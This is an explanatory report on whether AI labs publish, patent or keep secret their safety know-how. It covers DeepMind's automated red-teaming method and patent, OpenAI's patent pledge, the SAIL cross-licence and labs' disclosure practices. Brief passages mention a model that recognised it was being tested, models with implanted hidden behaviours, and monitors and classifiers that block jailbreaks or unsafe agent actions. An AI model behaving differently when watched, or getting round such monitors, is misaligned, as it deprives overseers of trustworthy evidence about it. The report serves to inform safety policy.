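# Norms against withholding AI safety know-how: open sharing, patents and secrecy

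## What is safety know-how, and how can a company withhold it?

Safety know-how consists of the techniques, tools, test results and incident findings that help a developer make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. Universities, non-profits and governments produce some of it. Much of the rest comes from labs, meaning companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability, because they have the newest models to study. These companies compete, and each decides for itself whether to publish, patent or keep secret a discovery that would make every lab's models safer. A lab withholds safety know-how when it keeps others from using it through secrecy, delay or patent enforcement. How far norms can discourage this depends partly on what the law lets an inventor do and partly on the type of know-how.

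Automated red teaming is one example of safety know-how. Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults before somebody else does. Chatbot developers used to rely on people to write the attacks by hand, which is expensive and limits the number and variety of attacks. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used a language model to write them instead. One model writes test questions, the chatbot under test answers them, and a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) flags the harmful answers.

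The team, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, tried this on a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, looking for offensive replies. They generated half a million questions with a simple prompt, and 3.7% drew offensive replies, which gave them 18,444 failures to study. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the question-writing model for provoking offensive replies, and the rate passed 40%. But 78% of the questions now contained the word "invisible", because the model had learned to keep asking the chatbot what it would do if nobody could see it. With a somewhat stronger penalty for drifting from its original way of writing, the model produced questions about as difficult and varied as those of paid human attackers. The right setting for that penalty is also know-how, since a lab that knew only the three steps would have to find it for itself.

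DeepMind's researchers published the procedure, so any competitor could run it on its own chatbot and outsiders could check and improve it. If DeepMind had patented the procedure and enforced the patent, competitors could still have read about it but would have needed permission to use it. If DeepMind had kept it secret, competitors would have continued paying people to write attacks until one of them had the same idea, which might not have taken long because the idea is simple.

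### Four kinds of know-how

Automated red teaming is a method. Tools and datasets are what a developer uses to carry it out, such as software, classifiers and collections of test questions. DeepMind's method relied on open data from a competitor. Perez and colleagues trained their classifier on a dataset from researchers at Facebook, made up of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot.

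Evaluation results record what testing found about a particular model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, gives an example. Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, noticed that Anthropic's Claude 4.6 often said it was aware of being tested, and concluded that its tests could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment. Any other lab that learns this has reason to doubt its own tests. The agenda also recommends that evaluators document the system version, the task, the criteria for success and how hard they tried to draw out the model's abilities. A lab that publishes a score without these details withholds much of the result.

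Incident reports describe what went wrong while a model was in use. Casper and colleagues cite Anthropic's detailed account of a largely automated set of cyberattacks in 2025, in which attackers misused one of its models. A competitor that receives such a report in time can look for the same pattern among its own users.

US law lets a lab patent only some safety know-how. The statute covers "any new and useful process, machine, manufacture, or composition of matter", according to patent office text reprinted in FindLaw's *What Can Be Patented*. A process includes a method, so safety methods can qualify, as can the technical process that a software tool carries out. But courts do not allow patents on abstract ideas. *Who owns artificial intelligence?* (Calvin and Leung, 2020), a study of companies' intellectual-property strategies, notes that the Supreme Court's 2014 decision in *Alice Corp.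 v. CLS Bank* made broad software patents harder to obtain and enforce. A claim to the general idea of testing one model with another would be weak, but a claim to a specific sequence of technical steps would stand a better chance.

Datasets, evaluation results and incident reports, considered only as information, do not fit the statute's list of what can be patented. A lab might patent a new testing method or a fix it developed after an incident, but it cannot patent the fact that a model failed. Companies withhold such findings by keeping them secret or delaying their release, so a norm that dealt only with patents would not cover them.

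### How a patent works

A patent is a time-limited right to stop others from using an invention. According to AIPLA's *Patents*, an introduction from an American association of intellectual-property lawyers, Congress allows this right to encourage inventors to disclose technical advances and to invest in bringing them to market.

A lab seeking a US patent first files an application with the Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO). The application describes the invention and ends with claims, which are numbered sentences defining what the patent would cover. A claim on automated red teaming might list the three steps above, each with some technical detail. A competitor infringes the claim by carrying out every step, and can generally avoid infringing it by leaving one out.

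A patent application is confidential at first. Under the statute, reproduced in OpenJurist's *35 USC 122*, the patent office must publish it promptly once 18 months have passed since the earliest filing date. USPTO guidance lets applicants request nonpublication if they do not intend to file in countries that publish at 18 months, and the application then stays confidential until the patent issues. The lab remains free to publish its method sooner. If it does not, the method could become public only after openly downloadable models had caught up with the models it was meant to test, since Casper and colleagues put the open models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier.

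An examiner then compares the claims with earlier patents and publications (prior art). The invention must be new, useful and non-obvious, according to *What is a Patent?*, a US government guide. Examiners often object, and applicants often respond by narrowing their claims. If the examiner approves the claims, the patent lasts 20 years from the filing date, as long as the owner pays the upkeep fees. In 2020, Calvin and Leung listed these fees as $1,600, $3,600 and $7,400 for a large company, a total of $12,600 per patent, which is negligible for a lab.

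Owning a patent does not by itself stop others from using the method. The owner must enforce the patent without help from the patent office, and it has effect only in the country that issued it, according to SMU's library guide *Patents*. The owner has to find someone using the method, then sell them a licence or sue. The accused company can argue that what it does differs from what the claims describe, or that the patent is invalid. If a court finds the patent invalid, the right ends. Infringement may be hard to detect with safety methods, since red teaming happens inside a company before release and leaves little trace in the product. Many owners also have no plan to sue. Calvin and Leung found that large AI developers patent aggressively while sharing the same technology freely, because a stock of patents lets a company threaten a countersuit if it is sued. An unenforced patent withholds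 a method only from competitors who avoid it out of caution.

A patent can also disclose less than the bargain implies. *The U.S. Patent System*, an archived government page from 2004, says that most countries do not require applicants to reveal the best way of carrying out the invention. American law does, but since a 2011 reform courts can no longer invalidate a patent for leaving it out. A lab could therefore patent the steps of automated red teaming and keep its best prompts secret.

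### How secrecy works, and how publication can block a patent

A trade secret requires no application or fee. The main US federal statute, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, sets two conditions. The owner must take reasonable measures to keep the information secret, such as confidentiality agreements and limits on access. The information must also have economic value because competitors do not generally know it and could not readily find it out by proper means. Each of the four kinds of know-how can qualify, including records of failed safety experiments.

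Trade secret protection ends when the information becomes public, whether the owner published it, guarded it carelessly or suffered a leak. Until then, the law forbids obtaining it by improper means, such as theft, bribery or breach of a duty of confidence. The law expressly permits reverse engineering and independent discovery. Otherwise, a company could stop others from using what they had worked out for themselves, which would give it a right as strong as a patent that never expired, without having to give the public anything in return.

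| | Can a competitor learn the method? | Can it use the method without permission? | What if it makes the same discovery itself? | When does the restriction end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication without a patent | Yes | Yes | Free to use it | There is none |
| Enforced patent | Yes, usually 18 months after filing at the latest | No | Still needs a licence | About 20 years after filing, or earlier if the patent lapses or falls in court |
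| Trade secret | Not by proper means, unless it works the method out | Yes, once it has worked the method out | Free to use it | When the secret gets out |

A patent binds even a competitor who had the idea independently, but secrecy is worse for safety in one respect. A competitor who can read a patent knows that the problem exists and that somebody has a solution, and can ask for a licence or design a different solution. If the solution is secret, the competitor may not know there is anything to ask for. Outsiders also cannot easily measure how much secrecy there is. Calvin and Leung left trade secrets out of their analysis because the information was so difficult to obtain. Secrets do leak as people change jobs, however. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), the philosopher Nick Bostrom names the movement of staff and interns as an important route for ideas.

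Secrecy is also risky for the lab, because a competitor who rediscovers the method may patent it. US law gives a defence to a company that had already used the method commercially for at least a year, but the rules vary elsewhere. To prevent this, a lab can publish the method so that nobody can patent it later, which is called defensive publication. It works because an invention may not be patentable if somebody has already described it in print, according to the People's Law Library, a legal self-help site. Any sufficiently detailed paper has the same effect, even if it was published for another reason.

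Publishing a method gives only partial protection against patents. It blocks later patents on what the publication describes and on obvious variations, but a competitor can still patent a non-obvious improvement, and applications filed earlier are unaffected. Publishing also doesn't prove that a company has given up its own patent rights. In most countries a company must file before any public disclosure, but it can then publish as soon as the next day. In the United States it can publish first and file within a year.

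### Why safety know-how resembles a public good

Economists sort goods by two properties. A good is rivalrous if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if its owner can keep others from using it. Ocean fish are rivalrous, but it is hard to keep people from catching them. A stable climate is neither rivalrous nor excludable, which makes it a public good. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies this scheme to AI safety. When applying it, it helps to distinguish safety know-how from the safety that comes from using it.

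Know-how is non-rivalrous, so DeepMind could keep using automated red teaming however many competitors adopted it. But patents and secrecy make know-how excludable, at least for a time, and economists call a non-rivalrous but excludable good a club good. Blomquist and colleagues expect the exclusion to be temporary, since advances in safety tend to influence practice across the field eventually. This is less reassuring if the harm could occur before the know-how spreads.

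The benefits of safety itself are much harder to restrict. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for public training data, notes that a person does not have to pay to benefit from a system's safe operation. Competitors benefit too. Casper and colleagues argue that a few high-profile incidents anywhere can create unease that holds the whole technology back. They compare AI developers with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but collaborate on safety information. By this argument, a lab benefits when its rivals become safer, even if it gave them the means for free.

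Public goods tend to be undersupplied, because whoever pays for them gets only part of the benefit and everyone else can wait for someone else to pay. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* applies this to data that makes models safer, which each developer has a reason to let another collect. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about exploratory safety research, where the costs come early and the results also benefit others. Both papers argue from theory and don't measure the shortfall.

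The same theory also gives an argument against too much sharing, since a company that cannot profit from its ideas may invest less in developing them. For AI research in general, Bostrom finds that one developer's voluntary openness probably speeds progress, whereas a cultural norm pushing all developers towards openness has an ambiguous effect, because it also reduces what each can expect to earn. But he writes that openness about safety techniques "seems unambiguously good", provided it does not spill over too much into openness about other things. That condition matters because some findings help people misuse models or make models more capable, and a later section covers these dual-use findings. Whether a lab ever gains more from safer rivals than it loses by giving away its advantage also needs fuller treatment.

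Sharing know-how also doesn't ensure that developers use it. Casper and colleagues observe that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. In those cases, the developers had not applied the methods.

### What a norm is

A norm is a shared expectation about how members of a group ought to behave, which they back with approval and disapproval. A sharing norm is the expectation that those who have safety know-how will share it. It differs from a law, which the state makes and enforces, and from a contract, which binds only those who agreed to it and can be enforced in court, though both can grow out of norms. It also differs from a habit. If a lab publishes its red-teaming methods every year and then stops, and nobody thinks worse of it, publishing was a habit. If researchers complain, applicants go elsewhere and the lab feels obliged to give a reason, there was a norm.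 Years of regular publication cannot show which it was, because the difference appears only in how people react when a lab stops.

Professional norms bind individuals as members of an occupation, even when they change employers. In 1942, the sociologist Robert Merton described one such norm among scientists, that findings belong to the community and the discoverer can claim only recognition and esteem. Industry norms bind firms. Other firms, customers, investors and governments enforce them, and they can survive a complete change of staff. Professional and industry norms can conflict inside a single lab. A researcher may believe that a safety finding ought to be public while the company owns the finding and the employment contract forbids disclosure. The professional norm does not override the contract, but it can make it harder for the company to withhold the finding.

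Something like this happened at Apple. According to Calvin and Leung, the company's culture of secrecy made it hard to recruit leading machine-learning researchers, who wanted to publish, and in 2017 Apple started a machine-learning journal and let its researchers present their work at conferences. This is only one case, and the researchers' motive may have been less principled than Merton's norm suggests. Bostrom points out that publishing lets researchers show their skill to future employers. He adds that this gives companies a reason to avoid secrecy but not necessarily patents, since a patented method can still build its inventor's reputation. A company could therefore publish everything its researchers wanted to publish and still sue competitors for using the methods it had patented.

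## Which safety techniques are patented, and do patent pledges keep them open?

Google could do this with automated red teaming. On 10 June 2025 the US patent office granted patent 12,327,421, "Using automatically uncovered failure cases to improve the performance of neural networks". Patent Leaderboard, a website that ranks inventors, lists it under Google, DeepMind's parent company. Listings of the patent, including Patent Leaderboard's *Geoffrey Irving*, name four inventors: Ethan Perez, Saffron Huang, Geoffrey Irving and Nathaniel McAleese-Park, who publishes as Nat McAleese. Perez and eight colleagues, including the other three inventors, described the method in a 2022 paper.

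### What the red-teaming patent covers

The patent appears to come from a 2023 application with almost the same title, *Performance of a Neural Network Using Automatically Uncovered Failure Cases*. The application's content matches the paper by Perez and colleagues. It uses Gopher, the DeepMind model they attacked, as its example chatbot, and for the classifier it cites the Facebook researchers whose data they used. It also covers their refinements, such as reinforcement learning with a penalty that keeps the questions varied.

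The patent office published the application on 27 July 2023. Applications are usually published 18 months after filing, so DeepMind probably filed in late January 2022, shortly before Perez and colleagues announced the paper on 7 February. Filing before the announcement preserved the option of seeking patents outside the United States. If Google pays the fees, the US patent could last into the early 2040s.

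Claim 1 of the application covers a computer-run method with three steps:

1. A neural network generates a set of test inputs.
2. The network under test processes them and produces outputs.
3. The system picks out the inputs whose outputs fail one or more criteria.

Claim 1 does not limit the method to chatbots, text or offensive replies. Those details appear only in narrower claims, which add, for example, a classifier that judges the answers, and criteria such as misinformation, private information and text copied from private training data. Other claims cover software and computer systems that carry out the same three steps, so both a firm that sold a red-teaming tool and a lab that used one might infringe.

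A rival would infringe claim 1 by carrying out all three steps, as anyone who follows the 2022 paper does. Changing the prompts, replacing the classifier, or testing for dangerous chemical advice instead of insults would not avoid infringement. Nor would having a model test a copy of itself, since the description expressly includes that case. The surest way to avoid infringement would be to have people write the questions, or to use a simple program that fills in templates, because then no neural network would generate them. But either option would lose much of what makes the method useful.

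These are the claims as DeepMind filed them, and the granted claims may be narrower. For example, one of the narrower filed claims adds the step of adjusting the model so that it fails less often. If Google had to move that step into claim 1, a lab could use the method without permission to measure how often its model failed, and would need permission only to adjust the model using the results.

Red teaming leaves little trace in a finished product, but labs often describe their safety tests in the documents they publish with a new model. A lab that reported using one model to attack another would give Google evidence for a lawsuit. If Google enforced the patent, competitors would have reason to stop both using the method and describing their tests.

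### How many patents the labs own

Google files far more AI patents than OpenAI or Anthropic. According to Axios' *Patents for AI agents accelerate*, which uses data from the analytics firm IFI Claims, Google filed 671 US applications in 2025, OpenAI filed 27, Anthropic filed seven, and DeepSeek and xAI filed none. A manager at IFI Claims told Axios that some companies build large portfolios, some file a few defensive patents, and some rely more on trade secrets. So a company that files few patents is not necessarily open. xAI, for example, could have kept everything secret.

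A company's annual filings also differ from the number of patents it owns. PatentVest's *What Is OpenAI Actually Patenting?* (2026) counted, as of July 2026, 69 OpenAI patent families, which are groups of filings that protect the same invention in different countries or forms. OpenAI filed 49 of them itself and acquired the other 20 by buying the chip designer Rain and the database firm Rockset. OpenAI often files for the same invention in several ways, and PatentVest estimates that the 69 families cover about 35 inventions.

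Counts for Anthropic vary more, partly because analysts count different things. PatentVest found about 17 families. Lumenci's *Anthropic Patent Portfolio Analysis* (2025) found 18, comprising 61 patents and applications in eight jurisdictions, 40 of them granted and in force. GreyB's *Anthropic Patents* gives a total of 39. All three firms sell patent analysis, and their totals are better treated as estimates than official figures.

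PatentVest and Lumenci agree, however, that Anthropic bought nearly all of its patents. Lumenci classed 60 of the 61 as acquired. According to PatentVest, patent-office records list IBM on the oldest patent families, some of which date from 2016, five years before Anthropic was founded. The number of patents Anthropic holds is therefore a very poor guide to what its own researchers have invented, and an even worse one to which safety techniques it has tried to protect.

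The totals are also out of date because patent applications are published after an 18-month delay. PatentVest could see almost nothing that OpenAI had filed since early 2025. Labs may have changed their policies since then without outsiders knowing.

### Do labs patent products and leave alignment alone?

PatentVest read all 69 of OpenAI's patent families and concluded that the company patents its products but not the science behind them, including alignment methods, which are ways of getting a model to behave as its developers intend. The filing dates are consistent with this conclusion, since OpenAI applied to patent its Canvas writing tool three days before releasing it and its Sora video generator the day before announcing it.

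According to PatentVest, OpenAI patents what competitors can observe and keeps the rest secret. Anyone can study a writing tool and copy it, so secrecy can't protect it, but a patent can help. A training method can stay hidden on the company's own computers. If this is right, labs are more likely to keep the safety methods they use internally secret than to patent them.

But the portfolio does contain safety techniques. PatentVest's list includes:

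- a classifier that flags sexual, hateful and violent material and content about self-harm, built by repeatedly cleaning its training data and retraining it until the results settle;
- a tool that removes personal information from text, in which a large model learns to tell a public name in a news story from a private name in a medical record, and then teaches a smaller, cheaper model to do the same;
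- a model that checks new custom chatbots against OpenAI's policies before they go live;
- a monitor for agents that operate a computer, which reads the agent's own description of its next action and blocks the action if it looks dangerous.

PatentVest worked mainly from the patents' descriptions, and the legal claims may cover less. The monitor, for instance, is one part of a larger system for clicking and typing in other programs, so a competitor who used only the monitor might not infringe. Still, another lab could want these techniques to make its models safer, so it would be wrong to conclude from PatentVest's summary that OpenAI has no safety patents.

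Reinforcement learning from human feedback is one of the most important alignment methods. People compare a model's answers, and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. OpenAI published its work on the method without patenting it. PatentVest notes that this work now counts as prior art against everyone, including OpenAI, so nobody can patent the basic method. PatentVest's list also contains no patent on watermarking, which hides a signal in a model's output so that others can tell a machine produced it.

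The generalisation doesn't hold for Google. Its red-teaming patent protects an internal testing method, and the application also covers adjusting a model with the results. Baker Botts' *USPTO Appeals Review Panel Vacates PTAB Section 101 Rejection* describes DeepMind's application to patent a training method that addresses catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a model to lose an old skill while it learns a new one. The patent office's appeal board had rejected the application as an abstract mathematical idea, but a review panel set that objection aside in September 2025. The method isn't a safety technique, but the decision should make such objections easier to overcome for patents on alignment training too.

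There is too little evidence to judge Anthropic's patent policy either way. PatentVest found one family that the company had filed itself, for an agent that operates software. Axios counted seven applications in 2025, which suggests that more patents may follow, though some of the seven could belong to families that Anthropic bought.

### Patents as a deterrent

Calvin and Leung's point about countersuits explains why a company might patent a method it also publishes. Suppose two companies sell chatbots and each owns hundreds of AI patents. If one sues, the other can probably find a patent of its own that the first company infringes. The countersuit may cost the first company more than its original suit could win, so neither sues and both can keep publishing.

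A patent can deter lawsuits if competitors are likely to infringe it, even if the owner doesn't mind them doing so. Every large developer needs to test its models, so a patent on automated red teaming would be a useful deterrent. DeepMind may have published the method so that others could use it, and patented it so that Google could countersue a company that sued it, which publication alone would not allow. Deterrence would also explain why a young company such as Anthropic would buy old patents from IBM.

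The public record fits this account. There is no well-known case of a lab suing a competitor over a safety technique, and Lumenci found no lawsuits involving any of Anthropic's patents up to September 2025. But the absence of lawsuits is weak evidence that patents do no harm, because demands for licence fees and decisions to avoid a method on a lawyer's advice rarely become public.

Deterrence also fails against a patent owner that has no AI products, because the company it sues has nothing to countersue over. On 21 July 2026 the University of Tennessee Research Foundation, a non-profit that licenses the university's inventions, sued Anthropic in Delaware. According to IIPLA's *University of Tennessee Research Foundation Files Patent Infringement Suit Against Anthropic*, the foundation claims that Anthropic's systems infringe patents on machine learning inspired by neuroscience. Ritti (2026),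 in *US lawsuit against Anthropic highlights hidden value in aging AI patents*, reports that other researchers had cited the two patents widely but nobody had asserted them in court. She suggests that the case may prompt other universities to look again at their old AI patents.

These are not safety patents, but the same thing could happen to one. Google has reason not to sue over red teaming while it makes AI products, because its competitors could sue over those products in return. If Google sold the patent to a firm whose only business was collecting licence fees, the new owner would not have that reason. The method would still be public, but every lab that had adopted it could be sued. A defensive patent can therefore become harmful when it is sold, and the sale doesn't require any competitor's consent.

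### OpenAI's patent pledge, clause by clause

A patent pledge is a public promise by a patent owner to limit how it will enforce its patents. OpenAI's *Our approach to patents* (2025) contains a one-sentence pledge to "only use our patents defensively", as long as the other party does not do certain things.

OpenAI does not define "defensively". The word could mean that OpenAI will use its patents only to answer a patent suit, or more broadly that it will use them to protect its business, including by suing a competitor that had copied a product. The narrower reading is more natural, since the promise would be empty if it let OpenAI sue anyone who threatened its sales.

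Whichever sense is right, OpenAI's promise comes with conditions. Parties lose their protection if they "threaten or assert a claim", "initiate a proceeding" or "help someone else in such activities against us". OpenAI does not limit these conditions to patent claims. On a literal reading, a newspaper that sues OpenAI over copyright has asserted a claim, as has a lab that sues it over stolen trade secrets. Asking the patent office to cancel an OpenAI patent would be a proceeding, and a complaint to a regulator might be one. A professor who gave expert evidence against OpenAI might be helping someone else.

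A party that breaches a condition would also lose the pledge's protection entirely, because OpenAI promises to use its patents only defensively "so long as" the party complies. Suppose a small lab used OpenAI's patented tool for removing personal information, and later threatened to sue OpenAI for breaking a contract. OpenAI could respond by suing the lab over the tool, even though the tool had nothing to do with the dispute. The pledge contains no notice period, and no way for the lab to regain its protection by dropping the threat.

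Protection also ends for anyone who engages in "activities that harm us or our users". The activities need not be illegal or involve patents, and OpenAI doesn't say who decides whether they are harmful. A competitor harms OpenAI in the everyday sense by winning its customers. An outside researcher who publishes a way around OpenAI's safeguards may expose its users to harm for a while, even if publication leads to a fix. Competitors and outside researchers are also the most likely to want OpenAI's safety techniques.

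OpenAI does not say how long the pledge lasts, whether OpenAI can change its terms, or whether a buyer of the patents would have to honour it, all of which a cautious company would want to know. Although OpenAI mentions safety as one of its principles, it makes no separate promise for safety patents.

The case against the pledge is that its conditions let OpenAI sue nearly anyone it would want to sue, so it has given up almost nothing. A lawyer advising a competitor could not safely treat the pledge as permission. Meanwhile, OpenAI gets credit for openness, which may weaken demand for a firmer commitment.

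Even a vague pledge can limit what OpenAI does later, because people rely on it. Under the doctrine of equitable estoppel, an American court can refuse to enforce a patent against a company if the owner misled the company into believing it would not be sued, the company relied on that belief, and enforcement would now seriously harm it. A court would also be unlikely to accept that ordinary competition counts as "harm" under the pledge, since that would make the pledge meaningless. And if OpenAI sued a lab for using its content classifier, researchers and journalists could accuse it of breaking its word.

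This defence has some force, but it protects only companies that have relied on the pledge, and the vaguer the wording, the fewer companies will take that risk. The pledge is probably most useful to a small developer that would have used the technique anyway and has no quarrel with OpenAI, and least useful to a rival lab that has a large legal department and is likely to end up in a dispute with OpenAI.

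### Can a company take a pledge back?

An English case about Covid vaccines tested this. In October 2020 Moderna promised not to enforce its Covid-related patents against other vaccine makers while the pandemic continued. In March 2022 it narrowed the promise to vaccines for 92 low- and middle-income countries, and said it expected manufacturers supplying other countries to respect its patents. Moderna then sued Pfizer and BioNTech, seeking damages only for the period after that announcement. The two companies argued that the pandemic was not over and that they still had Moderna's consent.

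In July 2024 the High Court in London ruled that Moderna's 2020 promise did not protect Pfizer and BioNTech after March 2022, because a new announcement by Moderna had withdrawn its consent. In August 2025 the Court of Appeal upheld the validity of the patent the two companies had infringed.

If a court applied the same approach to OpenAI, users of its patented methods would be legally protected for what they did before OpenAI withdrew the pledge, but not for what they did afterwards. Moderna could end its promise early even though it had tied it to the length of the pandemic, and OpenAI has not committed to any period. After a withdrawal, a lab that had built a patented safety tool into its products would have to replace the tool, pay for a licence or risk a lawsuit. If it removed the tool before it had a replacement, its users would be less safe in the meantime.

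The comparison is limited, partly because most of OpenAI's patents are American and an English ruling does not bind an American court. Pfizer and BioNTech had also designed their vaccine before Moderna made its promise, so their position was weaker than that of a lab that chose a method because of a pledge. Such a lab might succeed with an estoppel argument, but it would have to go to court to find out. A pledge that labs can rely on only after years of litigation doesn't keep a technique open in practice.

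### Stronger ways to keep a patented method open

A patent owner can make a firmer commitment by granting a licence it cannot withdraw. In April 2026 Anthropic, Genentech, IBM, Meta and Microsoft launched the Shared AI License Foundation (2026), or SAIL, whose members license to each other patents on foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build other products. Between 2019 and the launch, the members together filed or acquired over 33,000 patent families.

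According to Mondaq's legal commentary *SAIL Membership Agreement Explained*, each member gives every other member a worldwide, royalty-free and irrevocable licence, and forgives past infringement that the licence would now permit. The licence binds any later owner of the patent, so the other members would keep their rights even if a member sold the patent to a firm that makes its money from patent lawsuits. They can also keep their rights if the member goes bankrupt. OpenAI's pledge does not mention later sales.

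A SAIL member can still suspend another member's licence if that member sues it for patent infringement over technology that SAIL covers, challenges its licensed patents without having been sued first, or materially helps an outsider do either. In these cases it must give 30 days' written notice, and the other member can avoid suspension by resolving the dispute in that time. These conditions concern patent disputes, whereas OpenAI's extend to claims of any kind and to unspecified harm. SAIL's agreement lists the only grounds for ending or suspending a licence, and none is as open-ended as harm to a company or its users.

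According to Legal 500's *Beyond Defensive IP* (2026), the patents that a member has licensed stay licensed after it leaves SAIL. New management therefore cannot reverse a company's commitment. The departing member usually loses its own rights to other members' patents, but if it has paid fees for at least three years, it keeps its rights to the older ones.

But the licence helps only members. Membership costs $25,000 a year, with possible discounts for young companies, according to Mondaq's *Beyond Defensive IP*. That is a trivial sum for a lab but not for an independent researcher. Legal 500 puts the membership at 11 companies. The nine that joined at the launch, plus Canon and Fujitsu, account for all 11, so neither Google nor OpenAI is a member. The licence therefore doesn't cover Google's red-teaming patent or OpenAI's patents on classifiers and monitoring.

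SAIL's scope may also leave out some safety techniques. It covers foundation models and the software and services that support them, but excludes end-user applications, interfaces, uses specific to one field, and hardware. A method for testing a foundation model during training would probably qualify, but a filter inside a medical chatbot might not, even if it used the same idea. MLex, a legal news service, reports that about 41% of Anthropic's patent portfolio would probably fall within the licence, although 95% of the portfolio concerns AI and machine learning. Whether other developers may use a safety technique can depend on how a lawyer worded the patent claims, which is a poor way to decide.

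Anyone can get an open-source software licence without joining anything. Under the Apache 2.0 licence, for example, everyone who contributes code grants users a patent licence that is permanent unless the user brings a patent suit over the software. The grant covers only patents that the contributed code would infringe. If Google released a red-teaming tool on these terms, a competitor could use and modify it freely, but would get no patent licence for a tool it wrote itself after reading the 2022 paper. Some other popular licences, such as the MIT licence, do not mention patents.

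A patent owner can go further and dedicate a patent to the public. US law lets the owner give up the rest of the patent's term by filing a statement with the patent office. Anyone can then use the invention, including a company that is suing the former owner. SawStop, a maker of table saws, conditionally promised to dedicate a patent this way. Defensive publication, which an inventor must choose before filing for a patent, has a similar effect and costs less.

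| Device | Who can use the method? | Can the owner withdraw permission? | Does it bind a later owner? | Can the owner still use the patent to deter lawsuits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pledge | Anyone who has not breached a condition | Probably, for future use | Uncertain | Yes |
| SAIL licence | Members, within the field it covers | Only on listed grounds | Yes | Yes |
| Patent grant in an open-source licence | Users of the released code | Only if the user brings a patent suit over the code | Generally yes | Partly |
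| Dedication to the public | Everyone | No | Yes | No |
| Defensive publication | Everyone | No | There is no patent | No |

Dedicating a patent to the public is the most reliable way to keep a technique open, but a company that fears lawsuits has a reason to refuse, because it could no longer use the patent to deter them. It would give up much less by granting everyone an irrevocable licence that it could suspend only against a party that brought a patent suit. Google could offer such a licence for its red-teaming patent and keep nearly all of the patent's value as a deterrent. A lab that holds safety patents purely for defence would seem to lose little by doing the same. Refusing would give others a fair reason to ask what else the patents were for, though it would not prove that the lab planned to sue.

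None of these arrangements requires a company to reveal anything it has not already disclosed. SAIL's members do not have to share their source code, data or trade secrets, according to Mondaq. A member could license every patent it owns and still keep its best safety tests secret.

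## What safety research do AI labs publish, and what do they keep back?

Labs give away some of their safety tests. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool in which AI agents set up situations to test how another model behaves. Anyone can download it and run it on their own model. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, where the company's researchers post papers, tools and short notes, lists 19 entries from January to July 2026. What labs keep back is harder to find out, and most of the evidence comes from journalists and current and former staff.

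### Tools outsiders can run, and methods they can only read about

Anthropic's Petri 2.0, from January 2026, adds 70 new scenarios to the original tool and makes the situations more realistic, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Bloom, a second open-source tool, writes tests for whatever behaviour its user wants to measure. AuditBench, from March 2026, contains 56 language models in which researchers implanted hidden behaviours so that others can check whether their auditing methods find them.

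Labs publish other work only as a description. In February 2025 Anthropic published a paper on constitutional classifiers, which are filters that block attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards. Experts attacked a prototype for more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a single technique that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request. Anthropic did not release the filters with the paper, so a competitor would have had to train its own. That month the company also described how it monitors models that operate a computer, by summarising what they do and then summarising the summaries.

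In these examples Anthropic releases the tools it uses to test models but only describes the safeguards that protect its products. It may have a good reason, since an attacker with a copy of a filter could practise getting past it.

A free tool such as Anthropic's Petri may also work less well outside the lab. In March 2026 Anthropic's researchers studied whether Petri's coding tests become more realistic when it can draw on resources from real deployment. Universities lack such resources, though other labs have similar ones. Anthropic's open-source release also does not protect users from Google's red-teaming patent, and Petri's procedure resembles claim 1 of the application.

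### What system cards leave out

When labs release a new model, they usually publish a system card, or model card, describing how they built and tested it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of how much they disclose in these and other documents.

Only four of the companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested their main model for risks before release and reported the results when they released it. Three (Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) reported how well their safeguards worked. Wan and colleagues counted a test as reproducible only if the company released its code and prompts, and only IBM did this for a risk evaluation. No company published enough for outsiders to reproduce its safeguards.

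The table shows the share of indicators that IBM and six developers of leading models met in the three groups closest to safety know-how. The last group includes reporting incidents and rewarding outsiders who find flaws.

| Company and model | Risks | Safeguards | Monitoring after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM (Granite 3.3) | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| OpenAI (o3) | 60% | 80% | 71% |
| Anthropic (Claude 4) | 60% | 80% | 57% |
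| Google (Gemini 2.5) | 20% | 40% | 43% |
| Meta (Llama 4) | 20% | 0% | 29% |
| DeepSeek (R1) | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| xAI (Grok 3) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All these models are now old, and the companies may have changed their practices. But competition alone can't explain such a wide gap between OpenAI and xAI, since both were selling chatbots in the same market. Wan and colleagues likewise conclude that a company's transparency depends mostly on how much the company prioritizes it.

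The average score across all 100 indicators fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but it's hard to tell how much of the drop reflects growing secrecy. Wan and colleagues kept only nine indicators unchanged, made several others stricter, and added companies that scored badly, such as xAI. Only seven companies prepared reports for them, compared with 14 the year before, so the researchers had to search for the other companies' disclosures themselves. Still, some companies had stopped disclosing things they used to disclose, which stricter scoring can't explain.

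A lab can also publish a system card late. According to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025), Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without one and published a simplified six-page card three weeks later. Google called the release a preview, but the public was already using the model.

### What the publication counts show

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) counted the safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They searched the companies' websites by hand and used a program to search arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review. The program looked for papers with safety-related words in the title and a first author at one of the three companies. They kept only technical work on building AI systems that are unlikely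 to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. Even published papers are easy to miss, and the researchers had to correct their first version because faulty code had left some out.

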